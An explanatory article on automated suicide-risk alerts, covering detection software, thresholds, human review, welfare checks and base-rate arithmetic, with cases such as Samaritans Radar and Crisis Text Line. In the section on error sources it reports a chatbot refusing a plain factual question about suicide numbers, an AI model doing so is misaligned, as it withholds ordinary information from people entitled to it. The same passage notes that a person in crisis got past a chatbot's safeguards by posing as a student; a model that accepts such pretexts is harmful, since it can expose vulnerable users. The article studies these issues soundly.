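# Human oversight of automated crisis alerts, from machine prediction to welfare check

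## What automated crisis alerts are and how they lead to welfare checks

An automated crisis alert is a software-generated notice that a person may be at risk of harming themselves or others. Companies, schools, hospitals and emergency services run such software on chats, social media posts, school documents, health records and calls. Many alerts lead only to a helpline number on a screen or a phone call from a counsellor. Others lead to a welfare check, in which someone, usually a police officer, visits the person to find out whether they are safe. In most systems, at least one person reads the alert before anyone is sent to visit.

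In an invented example, a woman posts on a social network at 2:10 a.m. that she does not want to be here tomorrow. Software that scans new posts gives hers a high score for suicidal language and, because the score is above a limit set by the company, adds the post to a queue for review. A few minutes later a reviewer opens it. He can see the post, some earlier ones and two replies, but he does not know whether she is alone, has attempted suicide before or is quoting a song. He judges the danger immediate and sends the police her phone number and approximate location. A dispatcher works out an address, and two officers drive there and knock at 2:50. They may talk with her and leave, or take her to hospital, with or without her agreement. The officers then file a report, and the company closes the case and may well never learn whether the reviewer was right.

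Real cases can move much faster. Rediff's *UP Police-Meta Coordination Saves Life After Instagram Suicide Alert* (2026) describes one from Meerut, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where a 25-year-old man posted a video on Instagram on 7 June 2026. At 6.53 pm, Meta, which owns Instagram, alerted a social media centre at the state's police headquarters. The centre passed his phone number and location details to the local force, and officers reached his home within eight minutes. They found him in critical condition and took him to a hospital, where he improved.

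The state's police say that this arrangement with Meta, which began in 2022, saved 3,011 lives between January 2023 and May 2026. NDTV Profit's *Meta Alert Helps UP Police Save Ghaziabad Teen* (2026) gives a police total of 4,237 by 10 November 2026. That is about 73 lives a month through May 2026 and about 230 a month afterwards. More alerts or a looser definition of a life saved could explain the increase. Neither article reports how many visits were to people who turned out to be in no danger, or whether Meta's software or another user's report raised the alert.

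### The stages of the chain

Every alert of this kind passes through some version of the same six stages: detection, threshold, human review, choice of response, encounter and record.

Software looks for signs of a crisis by searching text for particular phrases or by using a statistical model to score a post, a conversation or a medical history. When the score or level of concern exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alert or someone takes an action. A single service may have several thresholds, with a low one for showing a helpline number and a much higher one for contacting another person.

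In human review, a person examines the alert and decides whether to respond. If so, the reviewer or a colleague chooses the response. Outreach is contact by a clinician, counsellor or social worker, which the person contacted can decline. Referral means passing the case to an outside body such as a clinic, an emergency service or the police. Services generally act without consent only in cases of what they call imminent risk, which each service defines for itself. The same message can therefore lead to a police visit under one company's rules and a list of phone numbers under another's.

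The encounter is when somebody reaches the person, either by phone or in a welfare check. A welfare check can end in an involuntary hold, which is detention for psychiatric examination without the person's consent. The record is whatever remains afterwards in the files of the company, the school, the hospital and the police. It can affect the person for years, and it is the only material anyone could later use to work out how often the alerts were correct.

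A false alarm is an alert about a person who does not face the risk that the alert was raised for. A missed case is a person at real risk for whom the software raised no alert, or whose alert a reviewer dismissed.

Four measures describe how common these mistakes are. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. The base rate is the share of the monitored population that truly faces the risk in question over a stated period. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true. People often confuse specificity with positive predictive value, but a system with very high specificity can still produce mostly false alarms because so few of the people it monitors are at risk.

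Reviewers also make errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without checking it against other evidence. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response when people receive many alerts, most of them unimportant.

### Where the alerts come from

On chatbots and social platforms, the company runs the software on its own service and usually supplies the reviewers. Who responds varies. Meta passes some cases to police, as in Meerut. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its reviewers might refer imminent threats against others to law enforcement, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, reviewers who see signs of acute distress on a teenager's account contact the parents, and the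 company was still working out when to call emergency services if it could not reach them. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) compared six chatbot developers and knew of none that sent self-harm cases to the police.

School monitoring software, sold by private vendors such as Gaggle and GoGuardian, scans what pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices. Depending on the contract, the vendor's staff may review an alert before a counsellor or administrator at the school decides what to do. The school usually talks to the pupil or calls a parent. Police tend to get involved when an alert arrives at night and no one at the school answers.

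Risk models in health care instead use diagnoses, prescriptions, admissions and past suicide attempts. A hospital or health system runs the model to list patients whose risk appears raised over the coming weeks or months. A patient can be listed without having said anything. Clinicians review the list and respond, mostly by contacting the patients. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has run one such programme, REACH VET, since 2017.

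Crisis lines differ from all of these because the person has asked for help. Software may rank waiting texters by the apparent urgency of their first messages, but the counsellor who picks up the conversation both reviews the messages and responds to the person. Counsellors call emergency services when they judge the danger imminent. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines for this reason, fearing an involuntary hold.

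Public agencies run the emergency call centres at the other end of the chain, where call takers and dispatchers decide whom to send. In an opinion piece for the American policing site Police1, a former dispatcher says these centres now use AI to handle non-emergency calls, train new staff and summarise what callers say. He adds that a chatbot cannot simply ring 911, because the chat service often has no address good enough to send an ambulance to, the call would have to reach the right local centre among a great many, and the dispatcher would have no number to call back. In practice, then, call centres mostly receive alerts that began elsewhere, relayed by a human caller who may know little more than the alert contained.

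### Detecting, predicting and deciding

When people talk about software that "spots" suicide risk, they often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts, that the person will act on them, and that somebody should intervene.

Detecting an expression of suicidal thoughts is hard because people also joke, quote lyrics and write fiction, but a careful reader can often tell the difference from the text. Such expressions are also very common. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

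Messages are a poor guide to both who will attempt suicide and who won't. Most people who voice suicidal thoughts do not go on to kill themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A person can also approach a crisis and come back from it within one conversation, so a risk score can be out of date before a reviewer opens the alert. Past attempts and self-injury are the strongest predictors, but most AI systems have no access to that history.

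Not disclosing suicidal thoughts is not a reliable sign of safety either. The review *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* cites a meta-analysis of 71 studies in which, on average, nearly 80 percent of people outside psychiatric care who died by suicide had not disclosed suicidal thoughts when asked. The review gives this as a reason to look for signs online, where people may be franker than they are face to face. The finding is a fair reason to try, but it concerns what people tell an interviewer and doesn't show how many of them would have written anything online that software could detect.

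The decision to intervene also depends on what the intervention would do. A fairly low chance of harm may justify a friendly message, because an unneeded message does little harm. A much higher chance is needed to justify sending armed officers into someone's home at night. Saltz and Leibowicz report that people with experience of such rescues describe them as often fraught, particularly for minorities at higher risk of police violence. There may also be no suitable response available. *Multi-task learning to detect suicide ideation and mental disorders* points out that finding a person at risk is insufficient without an intervention to connect them to. It gives as a working example a classifier that sorted posts on a support forum by severity, which cut the delay before moderators replied. The classifier only had to rank posts that staff were going to read anyway, rather than predict anyone's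 death.

### Approving an action and stopping one

Companies and agencies often promise "a human in the loop". The phrase can mean either that a person must approve an action before it happens or that the action goes ahead unless a person stops it in time.

Requiring a reviewer's approval and letting the reviewer only stop an alert lead to different results when the reviewer does nothing, perhaps because they are asleep, overloaded or unsure. If approval is required, the alert waits and a real case may be missed, whereas if the reviewer can only stop it, the message or police call goes ahead and may be a false alarm that no one examined. OpenAI's Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can notify a friend or relative the user has chosen, requires approval. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a trained person reviews every notification before it goes out.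 A school system that automatically messages an emergency contact after fifteen minutes unless a counsellor cancels would not require approval, even if the counsellor looked at the same screen.

The two can also happen in sequence. A platform's reviewer approves a referral, and once the police have it, the reviewer may be unable to withdraw it. From then on, a dispatcher or the officers at the door have the power to stop the welfare check.

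### Samaritans Radar

An early public attempt at automated alerts had no reviewer of either kind. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a 24-hour helpline, launched a free application called Radar on 29 October 2014. Once a Twitter user signed up, an algorithm searched the tweets of everyone they followed. *Detect-S*, a paper on a hospital risk app, lists phrases that triggered an alert, including "I hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone". Radar then emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. In its launch release, Samaritans (2014) presented this as a second chance to notice a friend's distress. About 3,000 people had activated Radar by 4 November. Samaritans suspended it on 7 November and closed it permanently in March 2015.

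Radar's first problem was consent, because the people whose tweets it scanned had not signed up and received no notice. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016), Samaritans at first offered exemptions only to organisations and extended them to individuals after complaints began. Many of those complaints came from people with mental health problems, who used Twitter to talk with one another and said they would now have to censor themselves. They also pointed out that a follower could be a stalker or a bully, who could subscribe as easily as anyone else and get an email whenever the target was at a low point.

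Samaritans replied that subscribers saw only what they could have seen anyway, and stated on its website that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, disagreed in a letter of 19 December 2014, which the Information Rights and Wrongs blog post *ICO* (2015) reproduces. The regulator reasoned that a tweet would be given more weight in an email from a respected suicide charity than in a crowded feed. Samaritans had also stored the flagged tweets and the number of flags against individual accounts. The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the Data Protection Act, though it knew of no complaint showing that anyone had been harmed.

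The letter also mentions press figures suggesting that only 4 percent of the alerts were genuine, and it questions whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair to the people it flagged. Samaritans had tested the app on a large number of people, but most of them had some connection to the project. To support the app, Samaritans cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of at-risk tweets and actual suicide rates. Such an association may help a health department decide where to spend money, but it cannot show which of the people who typed "help me" on a given evening are in danger.

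Twitter already had a slower process for handling these concerns. When a user reported someone as suicidal, staff verified the report and, if they found it accurate, contacted the person with details for Samaritans. Radar emailed subscribers when it matched a phrase, without a staff check, and left the judgement to them.

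## How an alert is produced

Samaritans Radar used a list of phrases. Most later systems use a statistical model trained on past cases that developers have labelled. A label might be a counsellor's rating of a conversation or an entry in a death register. The model learns to predict the label for new cases, so its score is an estimate of that label, even if a reviewer interprets it differently.

| Design | What it reads | What it learns from | What it passes on |
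|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Words in a message or document | Nothing; staff choose the words | A flag when a word appears |
| Text classifier or language model | A message, conversation or call transcript | Usually people's ratings of earlier texts | A category or score, sometimes with a quoted passage |
| Health-record model | Diagnoses, prescriptions, admissions, past attempts | Usually later attempts or deaths | A ranked list of patients |
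| Queue triage | A waiting texter's first messages | Counsellors' ratings or actions in earlier conversations | A place in the queue |

### From keywords to a ranked queue

Crisis lines adopted automated sorting because they could not keep up with demand. According to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30 percent of chats and 56 percent of texts in 2020. Many services answer messages in order of arrival, so an urgent message can wait behind less urgent ones.

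Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, started in 2013 with a list of 50 keywords that staff had picked largely on instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". If any of them appeared in a texter's opening messages, the software marked the conversation as imminent risk, highlighted it in orange and moved it to the top of the queue. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* recounts that the software flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed "I am walking towards the bridge".

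The charity then trained a model on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors had rated high-risk in a survey after the conversation. The model used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often a phrase turns up in one group of conversations than chance would predict:

PMI(phrase, high risk) = log [ P(phrase and high risk) / (P(phrase) × P(high risk)) ]

Suppose a phrase occurs in 1 percent of all conversations but in 6 percent of high-risk ones. The ratio in the brackets is 6, so the phrase gets a positive score. A phrase that is equally common in both gets log 1, which is zero. Because the model scored phrases as well as single words, it could avoid flagging a texter who had lost a friend to suicide, whereas the keyword list would have flagged the texter for the word "suicide" alone.

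Crisis Text Line reported that, on more than 45,000 new conversations, the software raised 52 percent fewer false alarms than the keyword list, had a 13 percent lower miss rate and was 90.2 percent accurate. Accuracy, the share of all conversations the software sorts correctly, is the least informative of these figures, because software that never flagged anyone would also be more than 90 percent accurate if fewer than one texter in ten is at imminent risk.

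By December 2017 the charity had switched to a set of neural networks trained on conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide". Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports a sensitivity of 86 percent for people at severe imminent risk in their first conversation, but gives no figure for false alarms. The charity repeated the 86 percent figure in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, by which time its archive had grown from 65 million messages to more than 200 million. All these figures come from the charity itself, and the detailed ones are nearly nine years old.

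The networks used only the opening messages to predict the tag that counsellors chose after the whole conversation. In a queue, a false alarm makes other texters wait longer, and a missed case leaves someone in danger waiting behind people whom the software ranked higher. Both errors matter, but a volunteer still answers the texter in either case.

### Classifiers and language models

Chatbot companies have far more text to scan and usually no counsellor waiting to read it. Saltz and Leibowicz list what the main developers had disclosed by early 2026. Alongside its chatbot Claude, Anthropic ran a suicide and self-harm classifier that put a crisis banner on the screen. Meta supplied other developers with Llama Guard, a separate model that sorts messages into categories of unsafe content, including suicide and self-harm. Classifiers like these produce a flag that the company can act on. The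 chatbot's reply is separate from the flag, so it can be caring and give good advice without any alert reaching a person.

A general language model can also serve as the classifier. The developer gives it a text and a question, such as whether the caller is at high risk, and asks for one word. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which yields a score:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

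If the software takes the more likely word, the threshold is in effect one half. Developers can improve the answers by fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). Transcripts leave out how a caller sounds, and *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to sort hotline calls into three levels of crisis using the speech itself.

Language models can give different answers to the same question. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had a model read 2,977 incident logs from a British police force for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. For each vulnerability, the model first quoted up to two passages that might indicate it, then graded the evidence as weak, moderate or strong. The researchers ran the model on every piece of text five times. When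 it found no evidence, it nearly always gave the same answer in all five runs, and human reviewers agreed with more than 96 percent of those labels. The grade often changed between runs when the model did find something, occasionally from none to strong.

It mostly erred by flagging too much, treating hospital visits as signs of mental illness and hotel stays as homelessness. Reviewers checked 62 of its uncertain labels for mental ill health and rejected 23 as irrelevant, although they thought another 16 should have been stronger. After correcting for such errors, Relins and Birks lowered their estimate of the share of incidents with any sign of mental ill health from 29.4 to 22.9 percent, and for homelessness from 9.7 to 2.9 percent. They considered the corrected totals defensible, but found errors about individual incidents too frequent and unpredictable for the labels to be of much use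 in operational decisions, which include whether to raise an alert about one person.

### Health-record models

In its simplest form, logistic regression, a health-record model adds up weighted facts from a patient's coded entries and converts the sum into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as the number of admissions in the past year, and each b is a weight that the software fits to data from past patients. Developers generally use a suicide attempt or death within a fixed period after the score date as the label. This label is much closer to what clinicians want to prevent than a counsellor's rating is, but it misses attempts that leave no code because the person never went to a hospital, and suicides that are registered as accidents.

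The scores behind a list such as REACH VET's estimate risk over weeks or months, so clinicians can't use them to tell whether a patient is in danger tonight.

### What the labels record

Developers of models that read messages rarely have data on outcomes, so they train the models on labels assigned by whoever handled the conversation or read it later.

Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis chat service in Utah and nearby states, to train and test a model on the counsellors' own risk ratings. Counsellors had rated about 15 percent of the conversations above low risk. Against those ratings, the model had a sensitivity of 62 percent and a specificity of 93 percent. Four reviewers then reread 32 conversations that the counsellor had rated higher risk and the model had not.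 They judged 15 of the 32 to be lower risk, so nearly half of these apparent misses may have been disagreements with one counsellor's rating. But the counsellors had information that the model lacked, such as a client's earlier use of the service, and the reviewers judged from the text without knowing what the clients went on to do.

In the British police logs, control-room staff had flagged 358 incidents for mental ill health, and in 121 of them the model found no evidence of it in the text. The model found strong evidence in 220 other incidents that staff had not flagged. Relins and Birks looked at flagged logs without supporting text and found that many concerned dropped calls, prank calls or road traffic incidents. Staff may have known something from earlier contacts, or they may apply flags unevenly because a flag seldom changes the response. A model trained on these flags would learn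 the control room's recording habits.

Sometimes the labels used to train a model come from another model. Relins and Birks needed a model small enough to run on a secure computer, so they used GPT-4o-mini, a larger model from OpenAI, to label 10,000 examples from Boston police reports, then trained the small model on those labels. Any systematic mistake in the labels could carry over to the small model.

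Some developers label conversations by the action taken instead of by a rating. Crisis Text Line's founder said in the Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling* that the charity had used its data to ask, "When do we have to call 911?" *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) used the charity's conversations to predict which suicidal texters' cases would end in an emergency intervention. Interventions were more likely in conversations that mentioned lethal means, the police, depressed mood or anxiety, and in those where the texter wrote more than the counsellor. But this label reflects a counsellor's decision, so if counsellors call emergency services too readily in some kinds of conversation, a model trained on their calls will rank those conversations too high.

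Low and colleagues object more broadly to testing text models only on how well they reproduce human-coded labels. Before publishing a questionnaire, psychologists would also check whether it gives stable results and covers the range of ways people express the state it measures.

### A helpline in Lebanon

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem et al., 2026) traces the full process from a recorded call to a label and a score. The calls came from Embrace, which runs Lebanon's only suicide prevention helpline. During a call, the operator works through the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard interview, and records whether the caller has a wish to be dead, non-specific suicidal thoughts, thoughts that involve a method, some intent to act, or a specific plan. The researchers labelled a call "at-risk" if either of the first two items was present and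 "high risk" if any of the other three was.

The recordings stayed at the helpline, where software transcribed the Levantine Arabic and removed names. The researchers received 987 transcripts, but only 545 matched a service record. They dropped calls that had contradictory duplicate records, lacked the answers needed for the labels, or did not translate fully into English, which left 383. They could not check whether the 442 unmatched calls resembled the matched ones. They had also limited the sample to recordings of five to ten minutes, which excluded the longest conversations.

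When an operator had recorded some items as absent and left others blank, the researchers dropped the call if the blanks could have changed its label. Counting blanks as "absent" would have kept more calls, but it might have trained the models to miss suicidal callers whom nobody had asked about those items.

They fine-tuned several language models on about 80 percent of the calls, once in Arabic and once in a machine translation into English, and tested them on the rest. Operators had marked 18 of the 60 calls in the high-risk test as high risk. The table shows results for the main model in each language.

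| Model | High-risk calls found, of 18 | False alarms, of 42 other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic, after fine-tuning | 12 | 3 |
| English, before fine-tuning | 11 | 6 |
| English, after fine-tuning | 16 | 6 |

After fine-tuning, sensitivity was 67 percent in Arabic and 89 percent in English. With so few calls, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 44 to 84 percent for Arabic and 67 to 97 percent for English. The Arabic model that flagged nobody was still 70 percent accurate, because 70 percent of the test calls were not high risk. High-risk cases were also far more common among these calls than they would be on a social network, so the positive predictive value would be lower on a social network.

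Both fine-tuned models did worse on the at-risk label, where sensitivity and specificity were each roughly 75 percent. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because people speak directly about a method or a plan, while milder suicidal thoughts sound much like the general distress common in helpline calls. They state that the models at best reproduce the operators' judgement, including its mistakes, and that nobody tracked callers' later suicidal behaviour. They propose using such a model to pick out calls for a supervisor to review or follow up, once someone has tested it on consecutive calls as they arrive.

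### Tests of chatbots' replies

Several prominent tests of whether language models recognise suicide risk examine a chatbot's replies. One is VERA-MH, an open-source test from Spring Health, an American mental health company. One language model plays a user talking to the chatbot, and another rates whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI.

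*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge with human clinicians. The researchers, all affiliated with Spring Health, generated 90 conversations from ten user profiles, with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view.

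The clinicians' agreement was good for this kind of rating, but they still disagreed about a quarter of the time. The most common disagreement was between a rating of best practice and one of high potential for harm. The AI judge caught between 77 and 85 percent of the behaviour that a majority of the clinicians rated as potentially harmful, depending on which model was used. GPT-4o judged that in half of the conversations the chatbot had not established whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

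The simulated users were less convincing. Some were meant to be guarded and others open, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the intended level only 36.5 percent of the time. Bentley and colleagues accept that this weakens the test for people who disclose little, who are the hardest to detect. VERA-MH also does not measure the sensitivity of alerts, because it grades conversations without testing whether a company's classifier would have flagged them.

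A chatbot can also respond badly to risk that a user states openly. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who revealed one risk factor per message, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. They annotated 829 replies from one open-source model, OLMo-2-32b. The more risk factors a client had mentioned, the less likely the model was to invite further conversation. A separate classifier could have flagged all of these conversations correctly and left the model's replies unchanged.

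### Where the errors come from

Jokes, lyrics, fiction, slang and homework can contain the same words as a real crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 RAND study in which Gemini would not directly answer a question about how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, which a pupil might well ask for an essay. A person in crisis can also disguise a question as homework. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was actively suicidal when he got past a chatbot's safeguards by posing as a student doing research. Software that ignored anything resembling homework would have missed him. The SafeUT, Lebanese and VERA-MH studies do not report separate error rates for fiction, slang, quotation or homework, so they do not show how often each misleads a model.

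Automated detection misses some indirect statements. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written by Hanson for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of a test message that began "I wonder about death lately". The chatbot treated it as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Nearly a dozen US states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal content, and several of them demand "evidence-based methods". Hanson, however, knows of no highly accurate method of predicting a person's intent that works at scale outside clinical settings.

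Some risk becomes visible only over many messages. A user might mention sleeplessness on Monday, give away a pet on Wednesday and thank an old friend on Friday, and a classifier that reads one message at a time could flag none of these messages. In late 2025, the child safety organisation Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested four leading chatbots. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit single messages but kept missing warning signs that emerged gradually. This test again measured replies, and the chatbots' makers have since replaced the models tested.

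More text helps only if the software can process it. The older text classifiers in the Lebanese study could process only 512 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Every transcript was several times longer, so the researchers had to split each call into overlapping pieces and combine the results. Relins and Birks split police logs at 400 words for a similar reason.

### Differences between languages and groups

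The Lebanese study compared the same calls, with the same labels, in Arabic and in English translation. Of the five language models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned, four found more of the 18 high-risk calls in English than in Arabic, and the fifth found 12 in each. One of the four, a mid-sized model built for Arabic, found 6 in Arabic and 14 in English. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models had seen so much more English in training that it made up for whatever the translation lost. They warn against expecting the same result with other calls or another translation system.

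Their comparison used two versions of the same callers' words, so it cannot show whether a model works as well for women as for men, or for speakers of one dialect as for speakers of another. Studies often lack even a basic comparison between communities. The Sahar helpline answers in both Hebrew and Arabic, but Ma and colleagues note that its published study of risk detection used only the Hebrew chats.

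## Base rates, false alarms and the choice of threshold

In the Lebanese helpline study, the main model working from English translations raised 22 alerts in the high-risk test, and 16 of them (73 percent) were true. The base rate of high risk among the test calls was 30 percent. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity on a chat service where only 0.15 percent of users were at high risk, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts would be true because of the lower base rate.

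### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes a probability, gives the positive predictive value of an alert:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of the whole population that receives a true alert, and the second term of the denominator is the share that receives a false one.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people in a million. Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, much better than the SafeUT model's performance against its counsellors' ratings.

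- True alerts: 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350
- False alarms: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985
- PPV: 1,350 / 11,335 = 11.9 percent

The software wrongly flags 1 of every 100 people who have expressed no plan, but there are about 666 such people for each one who has. False alerts therefore outnumber true ones by more than seven to one.

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, which compares its detection to a test for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It gives no sensitivity or specificity for its system. It also warns that the 0.15 percent may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the figures for such rare events. The PPV in the example would fall to 4 percent if the true figure were 0.05 percent, and rise to 21 percent if it were 0.3 percent.

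The calculation is shorter in odds. An alert multiplies the odds that the person is at risk by the positive likelihood ratio, or LR+, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Here LR+ is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so odds of 1 to 666 become 90 to 666, which is again a probability of about 12 percent.

### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a person reads all 11,335 alerts, keeps 90 percent of the true ones and rejects 95 percent of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 true alerts and 499 false alarms, so 71 percent of the remaining alerts are true. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 135 true alerts, adding to the 150 cases the software missed.

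The 71 percent figure assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. A reviewer might reject 95 percent of ordinary messages from people who aren't at risk and still do much worse on the messages that reach the queue, because the software has already selected the ones that look most like a crisis. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt*, a study of a health-record model, gives a reason to expect this. It reports that most of the model's false positives had many strong risk factors and resembled the patients who did attempt suicide. A clinician reading those records would see the same risk factors.

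Let a be the software's false alarm rate (0.01), b the reviewer's (0.05) and ρ the correlation between their errors among people who are not at risk. The chance that the reviewer lets a false alarm through is then:

b + ρ × √[b(1 − b)(1 − a) / a]

The reviewer passes 5 percent of the software's false alarms when ρ is zero, but 27 percent when ρ is only 0.1. That raises the number of false alarms passed from 499 to about 2,660 and lowers the share of passed alerts that are true from 71 to 31 percent. A reviewer who passed 90 percent of true and false alerts alike would leave that share at 12 percent and only add delay. Correlation can also help with real cases, since those the software catches may be the explicit ones that a reviewer would recognise too. Reviewers who defer to the software, a problem known as automation bias, make the correlation even stronger.

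### Reviewer hours

The threshold also determines how much work reviewers have. The figures below are invented, apart from the base rate, and assume that each alert takes five minutes to review.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alarms | Share true | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 95% | 1,455 | 49,925 | 2.8% | 4,282 |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11.9% | 945 |
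| High | 60% | 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% | 158 |

At the middle threshold, a service with a million weekly users needs about 31 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week reading alerts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's user count at 900 million. At that scale, the same settings would produce 10.2 million alerts a week and need roughly 28,000 reviewers.

OpenAI told NPR that its reviewers for Trusted Contact are a "small team of specially trained people", but did not say how many users had turned the feature on. A small team could keep up only if few users had turned it on, or if the system raised far fewer alerts per user than in this example.

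As the threshold is lowered, each additional person found takes more reviewer time. Lowering it from high to middle finds 450 more people at under two reviewer hours each, while lowering it from middle to low finds another 105 at about 32 hours each.

### Expressing a plan and dying by suicide

So far, a "true" alert has meant one about a person who had expressed a plan. Very few of those people die by suicide soon afterwards.

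*The 9-item Concise Health Risk Tracking*, a study of a screening questionnaire, gives a US suicide rate of 13.5 per 100,000 in 2020. At about 14 per 100,000 a year, a million users would have 140 suicides a year, or 2.7 a week. In the same week, 1,500 of the million users express plans or intent. Even if all 2.7 deaths were among those 1,500, fewer than 1 in 500 of them would die that week. Of the 1,714 alerts left after review, at most 1 in 635 would involve such a death. The real proportion would be lower, because some people who die never write anything to a chatbot.

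These comparisons are rough, partly because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and may be at higher or lower risk than Americans in general. A weekly count also can't show whether the same people express plans each week. If the same 1,500 people did so every week of the year, up to 9 percent of them could die within the year, but if they were different people each week, the limit would stay below 0.2 percent.

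Suicide attempts are more common than deaths. An economic model of American primary care, *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021), uses a rate of about 174 attempts per 100,000 people a year, drawn from emergency department and inpatient data. That is about 33 attempts a week in a million people, still only about 2 percent of the number who express plans.

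Structured interviews also flag many people who do not die by suicide. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* examined the scale the Lebanese operators had worked from, using patients in a psychiatric emergency department, where the base rate is far higher than on a chat service. At most 1.2 percent of the patients classed as high risk died by suicide, whichever cut-off the researchers used.

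The other alerts can still be useful, because someone who describes a plan to a chatbot is probably in distress and may want help, whether or not they would have acted on it. But when a company reports that 71 percent of its alerts are true, the police learn very little about how likely the person is to die that night.

### When to act

Whether a 12 percent chance is high enough to act on depends on what acting would do. Let p be the probability that the person is truly at risk, B the benefit of acting if they are, and H the harm of acting if they aren't, with both measured against doing nothing. The expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)H. Acting is therefore better than doing nothing when:

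pB > (1 − p)H

which rearranges to:

p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit of a true alarm is twenty times the harm of a false one, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. Choosing that threshold means accepting up to twenty false alarms for each true one.

B depends on how often the response works. A phone call that would help one person in ten has a much smaller B than a call that would help everyone, and a response that helps nobody has a threshold of 100 percent. Any harm to people who really are at risk also reduces B, since a visit may frighten them or make them stop confiding in anyone.

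The formula applies to each alert separately, so the average PPV can mislead. Acting on an alert stops being worthwhile when its probability of being true falls below 4.8 percent. At the middle threshold in the table above, 11.9 percent of all alerts are true, but moving to the low threshold would add 40,045 alerts, of which only 105, or 0.3 percent, would be true. Of the alerts added by moving from the high threshold to the middle one, 4.8 percent are true, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

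Net benefit combines these results by subtracting false alarms, each weighted by H/B, from true alerts. If the software acted without review and B were twenty times H, net benefit would be 900 − 999/20 ≈ 850 at the high threshold, 851 at the middle one and about −1,041 at the low one, which is worse than having no alerts. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, recommend plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, because clinicians and patients differ in how they weigh the two kinds of error.

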